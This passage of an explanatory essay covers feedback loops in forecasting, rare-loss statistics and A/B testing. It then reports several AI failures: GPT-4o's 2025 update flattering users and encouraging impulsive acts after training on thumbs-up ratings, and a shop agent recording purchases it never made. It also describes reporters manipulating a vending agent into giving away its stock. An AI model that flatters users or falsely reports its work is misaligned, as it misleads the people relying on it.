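where *ε* measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, *γ* how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and *β* how strongly the slope of the loss reacts to a change in the data. For squared error, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the reaction factor has to be below 1. The proof requires the loss to be smooth and strongly convex, roughly a bowl with no kinks or flat parts. If any of the assumptions fails, refitting may never settle.

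A reaction can also work against the forecast. If a navigation app predicts a slow journey on some road, drivers avoid the road and the journey is fast. Suppose the actual time in minutes is 44 − 1.2 × the forecast. A forecast of 20 would come true, but if the app starts at 25 and refits to the latest result each time, its next forecasts are 14, 27.2, 11.4 and 30.4, with growing swings. If it uses the average of the last two results instead, the swings die out and the forecast settles at 20. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves more generally that refitting on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than refitting on the latest round alone. Old data helps here, whereas under drift it causes lag. Averaging wouldn't help in the dance club example with a factor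 of 1.2, because the forecasts there keep moving in the same direction.

An operator therefore needs to know whether a change in the data comes from outside or from the system. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies this problem for continuous streams of data. The most direct test is to vary the forecast. The club could publish 18 on some randomly chosen nights and 22 on others. If attendance has noise of 2 people, 50 nights of each would be enough to estimate the reaction factor to within about 0.1. If the change were only drift, the factor would be close to zero.

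Some forecasts are made so that people can avoid the predicted outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it. If the treatment works, the patient stays well and the log records a false alarm. A model retrained on that log would learn that such patients are at low risk, and might stop recommending the treatment that kept them well.

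### Why a stable point may not be the best one

Suppose a bus company finds that each bus on a route earns $80 a day times the number of buses running there, because people use a frequent service more. With 10 buses, each one earns $800, so the company takes in $8,000 a day. Running *n* buses costs $50 × *n*² a day, which is $5,000 for 10 buses and leaves a profit of $3,000.

Its software treats the $800 per bus as fixed and calculates that 8 buses would be most profitable. Once the company cuts the service to 8, passengers gradually leave and each bus earns only $640. Profit falls to $1,920, and the software now recommends 6.4 buses. The reaction factor is 0.8, so refitting converges, but to zero buses and zero profit, which is worse than any other number of buses. Each recommendation was correct for the data available at the time, so checking the software's accuracy on current data wouldn't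 reveal the mistake.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a similar mathematical example, in which refitting ends at the worst possible model. It also shows that a stable point can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. To find the best number of buses, the company has to account for how passengers react, which means trying different numbers, each for long enough that passengers respond.

Another problem is that a system that accounts for its own influence may do best by making people easier to predict, if its operator scores it on accuracy. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) notes that the broader effects of optimizing forecasts in this way are still poorly understood.

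### Rare extremes

Suppose a trading strategy gains 1 unit in 99% of trials and loses 200 in the other 1%. Its average result is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01

Yet the chance of seeing no loss in 50 trials is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. In that case every recorded result is 1, so the average is 1, the standard deviation is 0, and the software will report a guaranteed profit. The usual remedy of measuring the noise first also fails, because almost all of the noise comes from a loss that hasn't happened yet.

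After *n* trials without a loss, the highest loss rate that is plausible at the 95% level is roughly 3/*n*. This strategy breaks even at a loss rate of about 0.5%.

| Trials without a loss | Chance of this if the true rate is 1% | Highest plausible loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 600 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

It takes about 600 trials without a loss to show that a loss of 200 is rare enough for the strategy to gain on average. Showing the same for a loss of 2,000 would require about 6,000 such trials. The calculation also requires guessing the size of a loss that nobody has seen.

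Choosing between strategies makes the problem worse. If a loop gives ten equally bad strategies 50 trials each, at least one will almost certainly have a perfect record, and the loop will pick it (a severe case of the winner's curse). A loop can just as easily reject a good strategy. One that usually loses 1 but gains 200 once in a hundred trials averages +1.01 per trial, but a loop that drops it after 50 trials will usually have recorded only losses.

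Sometimes more data doesn't help at all. Suppose the chance of a loss larger than *x* is 1/*x*, for any *x* above 1. Losses between 10 and 100 are a tenth as common as those between 1 and 10, but ten times as large, so both ranges add the same amount to the average. So does every further tenfold range. The true average is therefore infinite, and the recorded average will keep jumping upwards however long the loop runs.

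Limiting a loss is usually easier than estimating its probability. If the strategy's operator can pay 0.2 units a trial to cap losses at 50, the average becomes 0.99 − 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.29. In a laboratory, a pressure valve or a limit on the size of an untested batch serves the same purpose. Stress tests also help because researchers can create the dangerous conditions instead of waiting for them.

### Tests on people

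Companies often use A/B tests, which give a change to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. Random assignment accounts for drift, because both groups are observed over the same weeks, but not for slow reactions or users who affect one another.

Suppose a shopping app starts sending more notifications and orders rise by 5% in the first week, but people get tired of the messages and the effect falls by 1 percentage point every week. A two-week test will show an average gain of 4.5%, but the average over 20 weeks is a loss of 4.5%. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang found a similar pattern at Google in 2015, where seeing poor advertisements made people less likely to click on later ones. Partly because of this work, Google halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search. A company can look for such effects by keeping a small random group on the old version for months.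 It can also give both groups the same version after the test, since any remaining difference must come from changes in the users.

Interference between users can make a test show a gain that isn't real. Suppose a delivery app's 100 couriers can make only 100 deliveries an hour, and the app gives half of its customers a faster way to book. These customers get 60 of the deliveries and the others get 40. The test shows a 50% advantage, but if every customer can book faster, the total will still be 100 deliveries an hour.

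The usual solution is to randomize whole cities, so that customers in different groups don't compete for the same couriers. This makes the test much less precise, because the independent units are cities rather than customers. If growth varies between cities with a standard deviation of 10%, comparing ten cities with ten others gives a standard error of 4.5%. Even with millions of customers, the test could reliably detect only effects of about 12.5% or more.

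### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included ones involving memory and newer data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

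Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the evaluations and the A/B test, despite the testers' concerns, and now says this was the wrong decision.

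The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up data as the new reward. If users reward flattery during training, they will also reward it in the test.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first statement, which said that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. An average rating also gives little weight to rare harm. If an update makes 999 conversations slightly more pleasant and encourages one person to do something dangerous, its average rating will probably rise.

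OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, saw by 27 April that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version the next day. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

### What the office shop learned

Anthropic's Project Vend shows how hard it is to tell whether an agent has learned from its customers. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once.

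The shop lost money in the first phase. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and turned down an offer of $100 for a $15 pack of soft drinks. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic concluded that the agent "did not reliably learn from these mistakes".

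The shop did much better in the second phase, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lists many changes, and people made most of them.

| Change | Who or what changed | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Newer Claude models | People | Not measured separately |
| Stock records that always show what each item cost | People | Meant to prevent sales at a loss |
| A required check of prices and delivery times before each quote | People | Higher prices, longer but more realistic waits |
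| A second agent as chief executive | People | About 80% fewer discounts, but three times as many refunds |
| Stricter prompts | People | Fewer unwise discounts |
| Fewer attempts to get a bargain | Customers | Less pressure on Claudius |

Anthropic says the required checks were among the changes that helped most. They served as a memory that Claudius couldn't lose, because people had written them into its instructions.

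A single measure can be misleading. Discounts fell sharply under the chief executive agent, but it also doubled the amount of store credit and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of this agent. Customers had also grown tired of haggling, so Claudius might have made more money in the second phase even without any changes.

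Anthropic could have measured what the agent itself had learned by running two copies with the same model, tools and instructions, and giving only one the accumulated notes. It reports no such comparison, so the improvement is good evidence that people can learn from an agent's mistakes and rebuild its surroundings, but weak evidence that the agent learned.

Later trials had mixed results. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, doubts that people could now run the vending business much better than the agent does. Petersson adds that simpler operations work best. When about 25 journalists at *Fortune* sent requests to another of the company's agents, it lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it hadn't. Any later decision based on those records would have relied on a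 false result.

Customers who set out to exploit an agent are even harder for it to deal with. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded the agent running a vending machine to give away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt.

Andon Labs has also opened a shop in San Francisco, managed by an agent called Luna. In August 2026, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had written the shop's attendance policy but lost track of it. Evidence of the lateness had been accumulating with each shift, but Pirate Wires reports that Luna made the decision only after people at Andon Labs prompted it to compare the worker's record with its own handbook.
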